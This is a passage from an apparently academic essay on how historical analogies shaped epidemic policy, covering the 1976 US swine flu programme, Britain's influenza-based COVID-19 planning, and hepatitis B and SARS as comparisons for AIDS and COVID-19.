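Sencer settled that question in a nine-page memo finished on 13 March. Lynn (1976) attached it to a briefing for the president, *Swine Influenza Program Meeting*. Under the heading "Facts", Sencer wrote that the virus was "antigenically related" to the one implicated in the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed 450,000 people, "more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans".

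Each part of that sentence was defensible, but by putting the death toll next to the resemblance, Sencer invited readers to connect them. He never wrote that severity can't be judged from antigens. Two items further down, he noted that the strain had been the main cause of human flu until 1930, but not that it had become mild. His sixth fact was the death rate in the 1968–69 pandemic, 14 per 100,000. Sencer and Millar maintain that CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with 1957 and 1968. That may describe what Sencer said in meetings, but in the memo 1918 is the second fact and 1957 doesn't appear.

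The advisers had not stated the odds of widespread swine flu, but Sencer called it "a strong possibility". He presented the choice as "go or no go", to be made at once, although only the order to the manufacturers was that urgent. He recommended that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and give it between September and November.

On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, heard about the virus at his morning staff meeting, where people began telling stories about 1918. Later that day, after Sencer had briefed him, he wrote to James Lynn, the budget director: "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." No epidemiologist had projected this. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Mathews had doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled. He had also turned a possibility into a certainty, perhaps to impress Lynn.

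Lynn's staff saw this gap and, in a list of uncertainties for Ford, wrote that deaths "may not be analogous" to those of the 1918 pandemic because doctors then had no antibiotics. They also asked what virologists opposed to the plan would say. Ford had this warning in his papers two days before he decided, but Neustadt and Fineberg report that Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, quickly disposed of the list at the meeting on 22 March. Cooper had heard terrible stories about 1918 from his father, a doctor.

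Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, and about thirty guests came to the White House on 24 March. They included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, but not Alexander. The president's talking points, which Cannon (1976) prepared in *Meeting on Swine Influenza Immunization Program*, included a question about whether there was enough evidence of a "potential epidemic" to justify a national programme, but none about how severe it might be. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He announced the programme that afternoon. Five days later, a draft directive for his signature stated that "this strain" had killed an estimated 548,000 Americans in 1918–19, although the 1918 virus was related to the 1976 strain and not the same.

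### How much the analogy explains

The private records suggest that several officials had 1918 in mind. Mathews wrote his note privately, to a colleague, before Ford made his decision. But in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg judge that some positive response was certain that March. Vaccines had arrived late in 1957 and 1968, which was reason enough to start production. The 1918 analogy is more useful for explaining why the programme covered everyone and why so few people wanted to wait.

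Politics also explains some of that. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that once scientists called the probability "unknown", he had to assume it was above zero, and no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the odds had seemed too low. One of Ford's aides called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because someone would leak it if the president refused. Fear of how voters would react if 1918 returned was enough to move these officials, even if they didn't believe it would.

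Other governments had the same evidence from Fort Dix and chose smaller programmes. Canada's advisers recommended vaccine for about half the population, and Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile. These governments presumably remembered 1918 as well, but most countries lacked the money or factories to copy the United States, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 1918 analogy.

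Alexander is a better comparison, because he advised the same agency and had the same facts. He also drew on 1918, and his example shows that remembering it did not by itself commit anyone to vaccinating at once. In a letter to Sencer that April, he argued that the severe wave of 1918 had come only after a longer warning, so the country could make the vaccine and wait for another outbreak. Sencer and Millar draw the opposite lesson. They note that flu broke out at an army camp in April 1918 but did not become widespread until late summer, so a quiet spring was not reassuring.

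### An illustration: expected deaths

A simple calculation, which nobody presented in March 1976, illustrates how much depended on the choice of source case. It multiplies the chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill to give expected deaths. The inputs are a population of 213 million, the two ends of the advisers' private range for the chance of a pandemic, and the death rates in Sencer's memo. Sencer gave no death rate for 1957, so the milder source case here is 1968–69. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes both the 1957 and 1968–69 pandemics as far less devastating than 1918.

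| Source case | Deaths if a pandemic comes | Expected deaths at 2% | Expected deaths at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–19 (400 per 100,000) | 852,000 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| 1968–69 (14 per 100,000) | 30,000 | 600 | 6,000 |

Expected deaths are ten times higher with the most worried adviser's odds than with the most sceptical one's, and almost 29 times higher with 1918 as the source case than with 1968. Advisers who agreed on the odds could therefore still have expected very different numbers of deaths. Someone who thought of 1918 and put the chance at 2 per cent would expect more deaths than someone who thought of 1968 and put it at 20 per cent.

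A more careful adviser would have given separate probabilities for spread and severity. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance of a pandemic and, if one came, a 2 per cent chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 pandemic. If it would otherwise have resembled the 1968 pandemic, expected deaths come to about 9,000, not 170,000.

The choice also affects how much the vaccine's risks matter. In January 1977 CDC's advisers estimated that flu vaccination caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills, for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated. Vaccinating the whole population would therefore cause roughly 1,100 to 2,100 cases. That risk is small compared with 17,000 expected deaths, even though the vaccine would not have prevented all of them, but it is a serious objection if only 600 deaths are expected. Nobody knew the rate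 in March 1976, but CDC's head of surveillance expected some neurological complications.

### What happened

The programme soon fell behind. In trials, a single dose worked poorly in children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress made the federal government responsible for claims. Clinics gave the first injections on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received one, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

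The pandemic did not come. In November, Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in a vaccinated person, and more reports followed. On 14 December CDC announced 54 known cases in ten states, 30 of them in vaccinated people. Two days later the government suspended the programme, and it never resumed mass vaccination. One CDC official estimated that vaccinated people developed the disorder at about four times the normal rate. A 2020 ProPublica interview with Fineberg puts the eventual number of cases at about 450. Another CDC official blamed the programme for a rise in measles, because it had taken staff and money from other work. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

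### A bad outcome or a bad decision?

Krause, who supported mass vaccination in 1976, defends it by comparing epidemics with the fog of war, because officials have to act before they know how far a microbe will spread or how many people it will kill. Researchers have since estimated that each person with the Fort Dix virus would have infected only 1.1 or 1.2 others on average, too few for a major epidemic, but Krause points out that nobody had that figure at the time. He adds that critics later accused him of the opposite mistake, responding too slowly to AIDS. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. They add that the programme's direct cost, $137 million, was tiny compared with that of a pandemic, but this figure leaves out the harm the vaccine did to some people.

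We can't judge whether they were right by whether a pandemic followed. If the chance was between 2 and 20 per cent, even a perfect decision to prepare would have looked unnecessary at least four times out of five. If swine flu had spread that autumn, the reasoning would have had the same weaknesses, though Fineberg told ProPublica that the book would then have been about the failure to vaccinate enough people.

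The stronger criticism is that Sencer treated ordering the vaccine and vaccinating everyone as a single decision. Manufacturers had to start at once, but the government did not yet have to commit to mass vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That would have protected the country against much of the danger without giving 40 million people a vaccine they turned out not to need.

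At a meeting in June where Sabin also argued for waiting, Sencer replied that most vaccination campaigns would take two or three months, while a pandemic strain could be everywhere in less than two. The programme's record seems to support him, since it reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks. But people had little reason to hurry while nobody was catching swine flu. When Missouri reported a single case in November, more people came for vaccination in New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut. One state health commissioner claimed that in a real emergency the state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. No one tested that claim, so it is unclear whether waiting for a trigger would have left enough time to vaccinate.

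Whether or not vaccinating everyone was the right choice in March, the case for it had weakened by the summer. Swine flu had not appeared anywhere else, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter. Alexander now said publicly that most people thought an epidemic was unlikely that season. Yet CDC's advisers reaffirmed the plan in June and again in July, and Ford pressed Congress to save it. His officials were still telling him that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, both of which had been true in March. Nobody had told him what evidence should change his mind.

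## From resemblance to standing plan: influenza and Britain's response to COVID-19

American officials in 1976 had about six weeks to decide what the Fort Dix virus resembled. When COVID-19 arrived, British officials already had a strategy designed for influenza, which the Department of Health had published in November 2011 and which was the country's only pandemic strategy. An official could follow it in early 2020 without ever thinking "this is like flu", because other people had made that comparison years before and turned it into plans and committees.

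*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, reconstructs how this happened. The inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and give evidence, so the report is a good guide to what officials planned. It is a weaker guide to why they planned it, because witnesses gave their reasons after the pandemic and many had a record to defend.

### What the planners assumed

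The department wrote the strategy after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, but it planned for something much worse. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. That rate is at the bottom of the range Hallett gives for the 1918 pandemic. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, it would mean 33.5 million people ill and up to 837,500 dead. The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

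The planners also assumed that containing or eradicating a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, either abroad or when it reached Britain, and that local measures could not be relied on even to "buy time". Healthy people would carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, and the government would depend on them to follow advice voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort. The planners never mentioned suppression, which means restricting contact enough to make infections fall.

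This was a respectable view of flu, and Ghebreyesus was still saying in March 2020 that nobody could contain seasonal flu. For any other virus, it was an inference from flu. The planners did write that the strategy could be adapted to a disease such as SARS, and officials expressed their confidence in it with the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything".

The government's national risk assessments, which describe the emergencies it should prepare for, encouraged the same belief. Those of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans, one for pandemic flu and one based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. In 2019 they looked like this:

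| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease, based on SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Could health workers contain it? | No | Yes |
| Main preparation | Managing illness and deaths nationwide | Specialist beds and contact tracing for small numbers |

British officials expected a disease like flu to be vast and unstoppable, and a disease like SARS to be small and stoppable. They had no plan for a disease like COVID-19, which was very large but still worth trying to stop. It had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, yet some places that reasoned from SARS had held it back for long periods. The expert committee behind the SARS scenario had warned that it could not estimate how large an outbreak of a new disease might be, but the department used the SARS figures anyway.

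### What nobody built

The belief that a pandemic could not be stopped had its greatest effect on testing and contact tracing. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious disease, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned to do either on a mass scale. Its job was to develop a test for a new disease and pass it on to laboratories, mostly in the National Health Service (NHS). The agency used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. If half the population will fall ill whatever anyone does, there is little reason to find out who is infected, except to monitor the disease. In 2020 the government had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch.

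Planning for quarantine and border checks also suffered. Officials had begun to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, but the department paused the work during a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had not resumed it by 2020. The department did not agree to a programme for ports, including quarantine facilities, until November 2019.

The planners expected to rely on voluntary advice, so nobody had worked out when a lockdown might be justified or what it would do to schools and businesses. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said it had made no plans for people staying at home for months, because nobody thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described lockdown as "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

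Officials had a chance to notice these gaps in October 2016, when more than 950 people rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. But the exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus. Afterwards a committee of ministers agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at "more radical measures" against transmission. The April 2017 work plan left out all three and covered matters such as hospital triage, social care, staff absence and the handling of bodies.

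Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a beast wanted to investigate different things from people who read about it as a virus. The flu plan seems to have had a similar effect over several years, because it determined what officials asked their scientists. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee that advised on new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials had filled its agenda and left no time for viruses other than flu. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, did not know of any request from the department to plan for other kinds of pandemic. Many witnesses blamed groupthink, and Hallett recommends outside "red teams" to challenge official advice. But even a committee full of dissenters would have given narrow advice if officials asked it only about flu.

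### The programme next door

Britain had people who knew how to trace and isolate the infected. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, a forerunner of Public Health England, wrote up the lessons of SARS and concluded that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary home isolation could control such an outbreak even without a vaccine or a rapid test.

In 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the NHS in England set up a programme for "high consequence" infectious diseases, which are often deadly and need specialist care. It focused mainly on airborne diseases such as SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. Testing, tracing and isolation were routine for such diseases. But the programme was meant for small numbers of patients, and its four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

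In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before, and drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. The department never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly carried out, but nobody finished the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. Exercise Cygnus followed eight months later, but nobody at the department or Public Health England looked at the two exercises together to ask how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

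Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the two programmes ran "in parallel". Hallett writes that nobody adequately explained the gap between them. The most likely explanation is that officials had sorted diseases by source case, so that the size of an outbreak decided the method. An outbreak too big for the specialist programme would count as a pandemic, and the only pandemic plan was for flu and did not rely on contact tracing. Neither programme required officials to consider tracing for a large outbreak, so they could leave it out without deciding against it.

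They may also have thought that someone else had dealt with the problem. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but did not receive it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

### January to March 2020

In February 2020 SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, recommended that officials keep planning with the influenza assumptions until they had better data on the new virus. Ministers had little reason to object, because a 2019 international index had ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) criticises "misleading assurances" from the health department and finds that all four UK governments failed to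 appreciate the scale of the threat. The Inquiry's first report had already found that Britain was ready only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

The government dropped that strategy's assumptions within days of each other. On 12 March it was still acting as though the virus could not be contained, and stopped tracing contacts and testing people with mild symptoms in the community. On 16 March it advised self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing, abandoning the assumption that healthy people should carry on as normal. On 23 March it stopped relying on voluntary compliance and ordered people to stay at home. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, later told the inquiry that the government had abandoned the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate".

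The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to the modelling it cites, a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports this as a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths. The inquiry adds that if the milder restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

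The estimate comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the inquiry of presenting a speculative model as historical fact. They are right that nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. A week probably still mattered a great deal, because infections were multiplying quickly. But even if the figure is exactly right, it measures the deaths caused by a week's delay, not the deaths caused by the flu analogy. Poor data and slow decisions also contributed to the delay, and we can't tell from the model how much each contributed.

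### Was influenza the mistake?

Hancock told the inquiry that planning for flu was a smaller error than what he called the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. This argument is convenient for him, because he inherited the doctrine, which the department had reaffirmed in 2017 under his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt. But Hallett notes that Hancock was responsible for the strategy from July 2018 and abandoned it only once the pandemic had arrived.

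Even so, he seems to be right. If the planners had chosen a coronavirus as their source case but still believed that nobody could stop it, they would have prepared for mass deaths from a different virus, and Britain would still have had no way to trace contacts on a large scale. Planning to slow a flu pandemic would have required tests, places to isolate people and border checks, most of which would have helped against COVID-19.

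Woolhouse thought it was right to worry about flu but said that it "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19". Planners had assumed that a response suited to flu would also suit other respiratory viruses, but in practice it did not. This is compatible with Hancock's view, because the doctrine was probably based in good part on flu. Flu typically passes from one person to the next in fewer days than COVID-19 did in 2020, which leaves contact tracers less time, so an expert who had spent a career on flu would have good reason to think tracing hopeless. But flu did not make the doctrine inevitable. The ministers who asked for "more radical measures" in 2017 were discussing a flu pandemic, and officials left the idea out of the work plan.

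A different explanation is a shortage of money and staff. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, said the NHS had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took civil servants away from pandemic work. The board responsible for flu readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018, and in June 2020 the government had still not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, said it lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios.

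These shortages help to explain why hospitals had so little room to spare and why the flu plan was unfinished, but they do less to explain the lack of mass testing. If the board had completed its 2017 work plan, Britain would have been better at triage, social care and handling bodies, but it would still have had no system for testing and tracing large numbers of people, because the plan did not include one. Scarce resources had a clearer effect on the quarantine work, which officials started and then stopped to save time.

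Either the flu analogy or a shortage of tests could explain the decision of 12 March, as in the earlier example of a health minister who has no test kits. Britain was short of tests that March, which may be enough to explain the decision. But the shortage was partly a result of the analogy, since planners who expected tracing to be futile had seen no need for a testing system that could expand. By March, convincing ministers that COVID-19 was unlike flu could not have produced that system in time.

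A plan made in advance ought to be easier to correct than a decision made in a crisis, because officials have years to correct it. In November 2018, and again a year later, officials recorded that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they meant a minor update. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry that documents this important should carry an expiry date, after which they need a fundamental review. This would work a little like the stopping rule that Russell Alexander wanted in 1976, except that a date would trigger the review instead of evidence.

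Building a testing system in advance would have been expensive, and it might have gone unused for decades. Hallett considers that it would "plainly have been worthwhile", given what the pandemic cost. Planners could have weighed the expense against the potential harm in 2011, though the judgement is easier after a pandemic. Their assumptions implied that more than one person in 100 could die, so even a modest chance of preventing some of those deaths would have justified substantial spending.

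### Droplets or air

In his speech of 3 March 2020, Ghebreyesus said that COVID-19 and flu spread in the same way, through small droplets from a sick person's nose and mouth. This belief came from a model much older than Britain's flu plan. In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued that most infections spread through contact or droplets that travel only a short distance. He wanted to replace the old idea that disease drifts through foul air, because he thought it distracted people from hygiene.

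Later experts accepted that a few diseases, such as tuberculosis and measles, spread through the air, but treated them as exceptions. Many health bodies counted only particles up to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across as airborne and taught that larger ones soon fell to the ground. In fact, particles several times that size can float for minutes.

People mostly caught COVID-19 from someone close to them, and health officials took this as a sign that droplets were responsible. But floating particles would also infect people mostly at close range, because they are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. The route matters because keeping a short distance apart and washing hands help against droplets and contact, whereas ventilation and close-fitting masks are needed against floating particles.

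WHO's early advice followed the droplet model. WHO told the public to wash their hands and stay at least one metre from others. It recommended surgical masks for most hospital care and tighter-fitting respirators only for procedures thought to release fine particles. On 28 March 2020 it said on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne".

That July, 239 scientists backed a public appeal for health bodies to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated places. In April 2021 it changed its public guidance to say that people could catch the virus from particles that stayed in the air or travelled further than a metre, and in December it used the word "airborne". Respirators were scarce in early 2020, which gave health bodies a practical reason not to recommend them widely. But opening a window took little effort or money, and officials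 could have advised it before they knew which model was right.

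## One source case, different lessons: hepatitis B for AIDS and SARS for COVID-19

In 2020, health bodies misjudged how a new virus travelled because they relied on an old theory about droplets. In contrast, American officials correctly inferred how AIDS spread in 1982, before anyone had found the virus that causes it, by comparing it to hepatitis B, a viral liver infection that people catch through sex and blood.

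### The pattern of cases

In the summer of 1981 the CDC reported that gay men were falling ill with a pneumonia and a cancer that mostly strike people with weak immune defences. Many scientists suspected that the cause lay in the men's way of life, such as having many sexual partners or inhaling "poppers", drugs that some took to heighten sexual pleasure. By July 1982 the illness had also appeared in people who injected drugs, in Haitian immigrants and in three people with haemophilia. Haemophiliacs lack a protein that blood needs to clot, and many replaced it with a concentrate made from the pooled plasma of a thousand or more donors.

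The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), a study commissioned by the US health department, describes a meeting that month at which CDC pointed out that more than 90 per cent of each of these groups had markers of hepatitis. That didn't show what caused AIDS, since people who share needles or have many partners tend to catch hepatitis B whatever else is making them ill. But it gave investigators a reason to look for an agent that spread like hepatitis B. Such an agent would explain the illness in both gay men and haemophiliacs, whereas poppers could explain it only in gay men.

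CDC's *Current Trends Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* (November 1982), a notice for hospital and laboratory staff, compared AIDS to hepatitis B. CDC wrote that the cause was unknown and that an infectious agent was one hypothesis. If there was such an agent, it seemed to need sexual contact or a route into the blood, as hepatitis B does, and was unlikely to spread through the air or casual contact. CDC therefore advised staff to take the same precautions as with hepatitis B patients. They should wear gloves to handle blood, clean up spills with disinfectant such as diluted bleach, and drop used needles into a puncture-resistant container without recapping them. AIDS patients should not donate blood or organs. Following the same analogy, CDC recommended a private room only for patients too ill to keep up good hygiene.

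Nobody had yet seen a hospital worker catch AIDS from a patient, so all this was inferred from hepatitis B. Evidence about AIDS itself soon supported the inference. In December, CDC reported on a 20-month-old in San Francisco who had received blood from 19 donors in the first month of life, one of whom later developed AIDS. If the transfusion caused the child's illness, the donor had been infectious before falling ill, as people with hepatitis B can be.

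### Why the comparison held

CDC connected AIDS to hepatitis B by comparing who fell ill. Symptoms would have given a doctor little reason to connect them, since hepatitis B damages the liver and AIDS destroys the immune system. In Khong's terms, hepatitis B (A) and AIDS (B) both struck people who shared needles, sexual partners or blood products (X), and the blood of a healthy-looking carrier could transmit hepatitis B (Y). X is good evidence for Y because the route of infection largely determines who gets the disease. In 1976, by contrast, officials could infer very little about how many people the Fort Dix virus would kill from the antigens it shared with the 1918 virus.

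The hepatitis B virus is also hardier and more infectious than the AIDS virus, so precautions that stopped it would stop the AIDS virus too. Later guidance in MMWR, CDC's weekly bulletin, therefore described hepatitis B as a "worst case" model. *Occupationally Acquired HIV Infection Among Health Care Workers* (Joyce, Kuhar and Brooks, 2015) recounts that CDC went further in 1987 and recommended "universal precautions" against infection at work. *Universal pandemic precautions* (Weber, Babcock and colleagues, 2020) reports an estimated 17,000 hepatitis B infections among American health workers in 1983 alone, but only 58 confirmed and 150 possible cases of HIV caught at work between 1985 and 2013. The low HIV figure isn't entirely due to the precautions, since HIV is harder to catch than hepatitis B.

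### The dispute over donated blood

On 4 January 1983 CDC presented its evidence in Atlanta to more than 200 people, including representatives of blood banks, plasma companies, gay organisations and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates blood. CDC scientists wanted blood banks to ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man. They also wanted a *surrogate test*, which looks for something that tends to accompany a hazard when no test exists for the hazard itself. The test they proposed detected antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus. If AIDS and hepatitis B spread by the same routes, many donors with one would have had the other.

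The blood banks rejected both ideas. Their officials saw donors as generous volunteers whom a prying question would insult, and they feared shortages. People often gave blood in front of colleagues, so a gay man who had told nobody might lie rather than leave the queue. Gay organisations objected that the question was discriminatory, and blood bankers hoped to achieve more by negotiating with them quietly. The Institute of Medicine reports that about 6 per cent of donors in a San Francisco trial of the test had the antibody, and most of them presumably did not have AIDS. Excluding them would also have removed a disproportionate number of donors from some ethnic minorities, whose rare blood types patients needed. Some blood bankers expected the test to make blood more dangerous by attracting people who wanted to find out whether they were infected.

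The two sides also disagreed about how well the test worked. CDC said it would catch 90 per cent of donors with AIDS, but the Institute's committee could find no published account of the data. Critics cited studies that put the figure between 25 and 40 per cent. Those studies probably understated it, because they had measured the antibody in high-risk groups, most of whose members did not carry the AIDS virus. In 1985 CDC published a sound study of donors whose blood had given someone AIDS, and 62 per cent of them had the antibody. The test would therefore have stopped perhaps three in five infected donors, while turning away one donor in 17. That seems justified for a disease that killed nearly everyone who developed it, but in January 1983 nobody had the 62 per cent figure or knew how deadly AIDS was.

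Opponents of screening also used a different analogy against CDC. They cited its swine flu programme, which had ended in embarrassment only six years earlier, as an example of what happens when officials act rashly. According to a Red Cross memo that month, "CDC increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence". The swine flu analogy was poor because AIDS cases, unlike swine flu cases, were already multiplying. Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, tried to get agreement on how many transfusion cases it would take before the blood banks acted. As when Russell Alexander asked a similar question in 1976, the meeting ended without an answer.

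### What people took from hepatitis, and what it cost

The Institute of Medicine concludes that doctors' assumptions about hepatitis also led to complacency about AIDS. Doctors had long known that transfusions spread hepatitis, and even after blood banks began testing for hepatitis B around 1970, 5 to 18 per cent of recipients still developed other forms of the disease. Doctors accepted this risk because transfusions saved lives. CDC had used hepatitis B to judge how AIDS spread, and the two diseases did spread in similar ways. But the comparison misled doctors who used it to judge how much risk to tolerate, because AIDS was far more severe.

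Many officials also misjudged the time between infection and illness. They assumed that AIDS, like other viral diseases they knew, appeared about a year after infection, or three years at most. In June 1983 the blood banks put the risk at about one case per million patients transfused. That estimate would have been roughly right if most of the people infected through transfusions were already ill, but the illness usually took much longer to appear. As an illustration, if the number of people ever infected doubled every year, there would be two infected people for every known case with a one-year delay, eight with a three-year delay and 256 with an eight-year delay.

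Blood bank officials may also have used the estimate partly to justify inaction. The Institute of Medicine argues in its conclusions that they chose a rate low enough to excuse inaction and kept to it throughout 1983 as contrary evidence accumulated.

In March 1983 the federal government asked people at high risk not to donate, but did not require the question about sex or the test. CDC's *Current Trends Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* (1983), which carried the advice, acknowledged that people who could transmit the disease might be hard to identify. Plasma companies had acted sooner. Alpha Therapeutics, for example, had begun excluding men who had sex with men in December 1982. It had the same facts as the blood banks, but it also had competitors and feared lawsuits, so its decision is weak evidence that it understood the analogy better.

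Blood and blood products eventually infected more than half of America's 16,000 haemophiliacs and over 12,000 transfusion patients. Delay in 1983 caused only some of these infections. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* notes that stored blood samples from Los Angeles showed HIV infection as early as 1979, so some recipients had probably caught the virus before anyone could have warned them. The Institute's committee judged that either measure would probably have reduced infections, but could not say by how much. From July 1983, Stanford University's blood bank used a different surrogate test, which looked for an abnormal balance of immune cells. In two years it screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586, about 11 of which later proved to contain HIV. Each donation usually goes to three patients, so the test may have spared about 33 people.

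Manufacturers could have protected haemophiliacs even earlier. They were developing a way to heat clotting concentrate to destroy hepatitis viruses, and in October 1984 CDC announced that heating also inactivated HIV. The committee thought companies might have developed the process before 1980 if doctors or regulators had pressed them to. Taking hepatitis more seriously would also have prevented many cases of AIDS, which was still unknown at the time.

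### SARS as a warning and as a comfort

SARS killed nearly 300 people in Hong Kong in 2003, and governments in the region prepared for a similar outbreak. Taiwan strengthened its disease-control law, kept a stockpile of masks and opened a national command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. In South Korea, a traveller started a MERS outbreak in 2015. The country then changed its laws so that investigators could trace patients through phone and bank-card records and regulators could approve new tests quickly. It used both powers early in 2020. In Hong Kong, most people were wearing masks months before the government required it.

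SARS had the opposite effect in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. De Ridder (2020), in *When the Analogy Breaks*, examined 1,258 online articles that two newspapers and the public broadcaster published between 1 January and 13 March 2020. In January, SARS accounted for 53 per cent of the articles' references to the past. The broadcaster and the newspaper *De Standaard* quoted experts who said that SARS had been much worse and that China was responding better this time. But the other newspaper, *De Morgen*, warned on 28 January that the new outbreak was taking on the proportions of SARS.

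The reassurance lasted until early February, when the death toll from COVID-19 passed that of SARS. By March the share of references to SARS had fallen to 18 per cent, and journalists were trying comparisons with the Black Death, the 1918 pandemic and the financial crisis of 2008. But comparing death tolls had been misleading from the start, because the number for SARS was final and the number for COVID-19 was still growing.

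De Ridder calls this an honest mistake, since the journalists relied on virologists and an outbreak no worse than SARS was still possible in January. The study doesn't show how many readers felt safer, though one financial expert told *De Morgen* in March that the comparison had left investors unprepared.

East Asian officials and Flemish commentators could agree on every fact about SARS and still draw opposite lessons, because they focused on different parts of its history. The officials remembered how the disease had spread through hospitals and asked what would stop it next time. The commentators remembered that it had gone away but left out why. SARS went away because health workers found and isolated the sick, so its end was a reason to expect the same result only where people were prepared to do the same work.

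### The feature that did not carry over

Even the East Asian reading was wrong on one important point. SARS patients were most infectious when they were seriously ill, so fever checks could catch most of them in time. But people with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill, so infectious passengers without a fever could pass the checks.

Quarantining contacts still worked, and so did masks when everyone wore them, because that included people who didn't know they were infected. Hepatitis B has healthy-looking carriers, so comparing AIDS to it drew officials' attention to silent infection, whereas comparing COVID-19 to SARS drew their attention away from it.

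### Other reasons East Asia did well

Data in *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* show that Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam had each recorded less than one COVID-19 death per million people by mid-July 2020. By the start of July, Britain had recorded 596 per million and the United States 397.

But Australia and New Zealand had recorded only four per million, though they had hardly any SARS cases in 2003 and, like Britain, had planned for an influenza pandemic. Neither has a land border, and New Zealand quickly shut down international travel. The review suggests that both countries also shared their Asian neighbours' alertness to new viruses, which would be an indirect effect of SARS, but geography and border closures may be enough to explain the result. Taiwan is also an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed to ordinary travel.

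The review also cites public trust, testing capacity and a greater willingness in East Asia to accept restrictions for the common good. Luck affected the early figures too, because skiers carried the virus home from the Alps to much of western Europe, while several countries further east escaped most of that first wave. Luck is a weaker explanation for the results in Taiwan and Hong Kong, since both had heavy traffic with mainland China. Memories of SARS probably explain why they moved so early and had the means to do so. It is less clear how much this contributed to the low death rates, because nobody can separate its effect from those of closed borders and capable governments.

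### Do past epidemics hold lessons?

The historian Robert Peckham objected early in the pandemic to drawing lessons from past epidemics. He argued that people who search history for lessons look for similarities and become less alert to what is new or particular to their own time and place. Two other historians, Guillaume Lachenal and Gaëtan Thomas, wrote that history "has no lessons" for COVID-19. De Ridder finds this too strong but agrees that comparisons can hide vital information, and the Flemish coverage supports that view. Even when reporters began to describe differences from SARS, they kept treating the similarities as more important until the death toll made that impossible.

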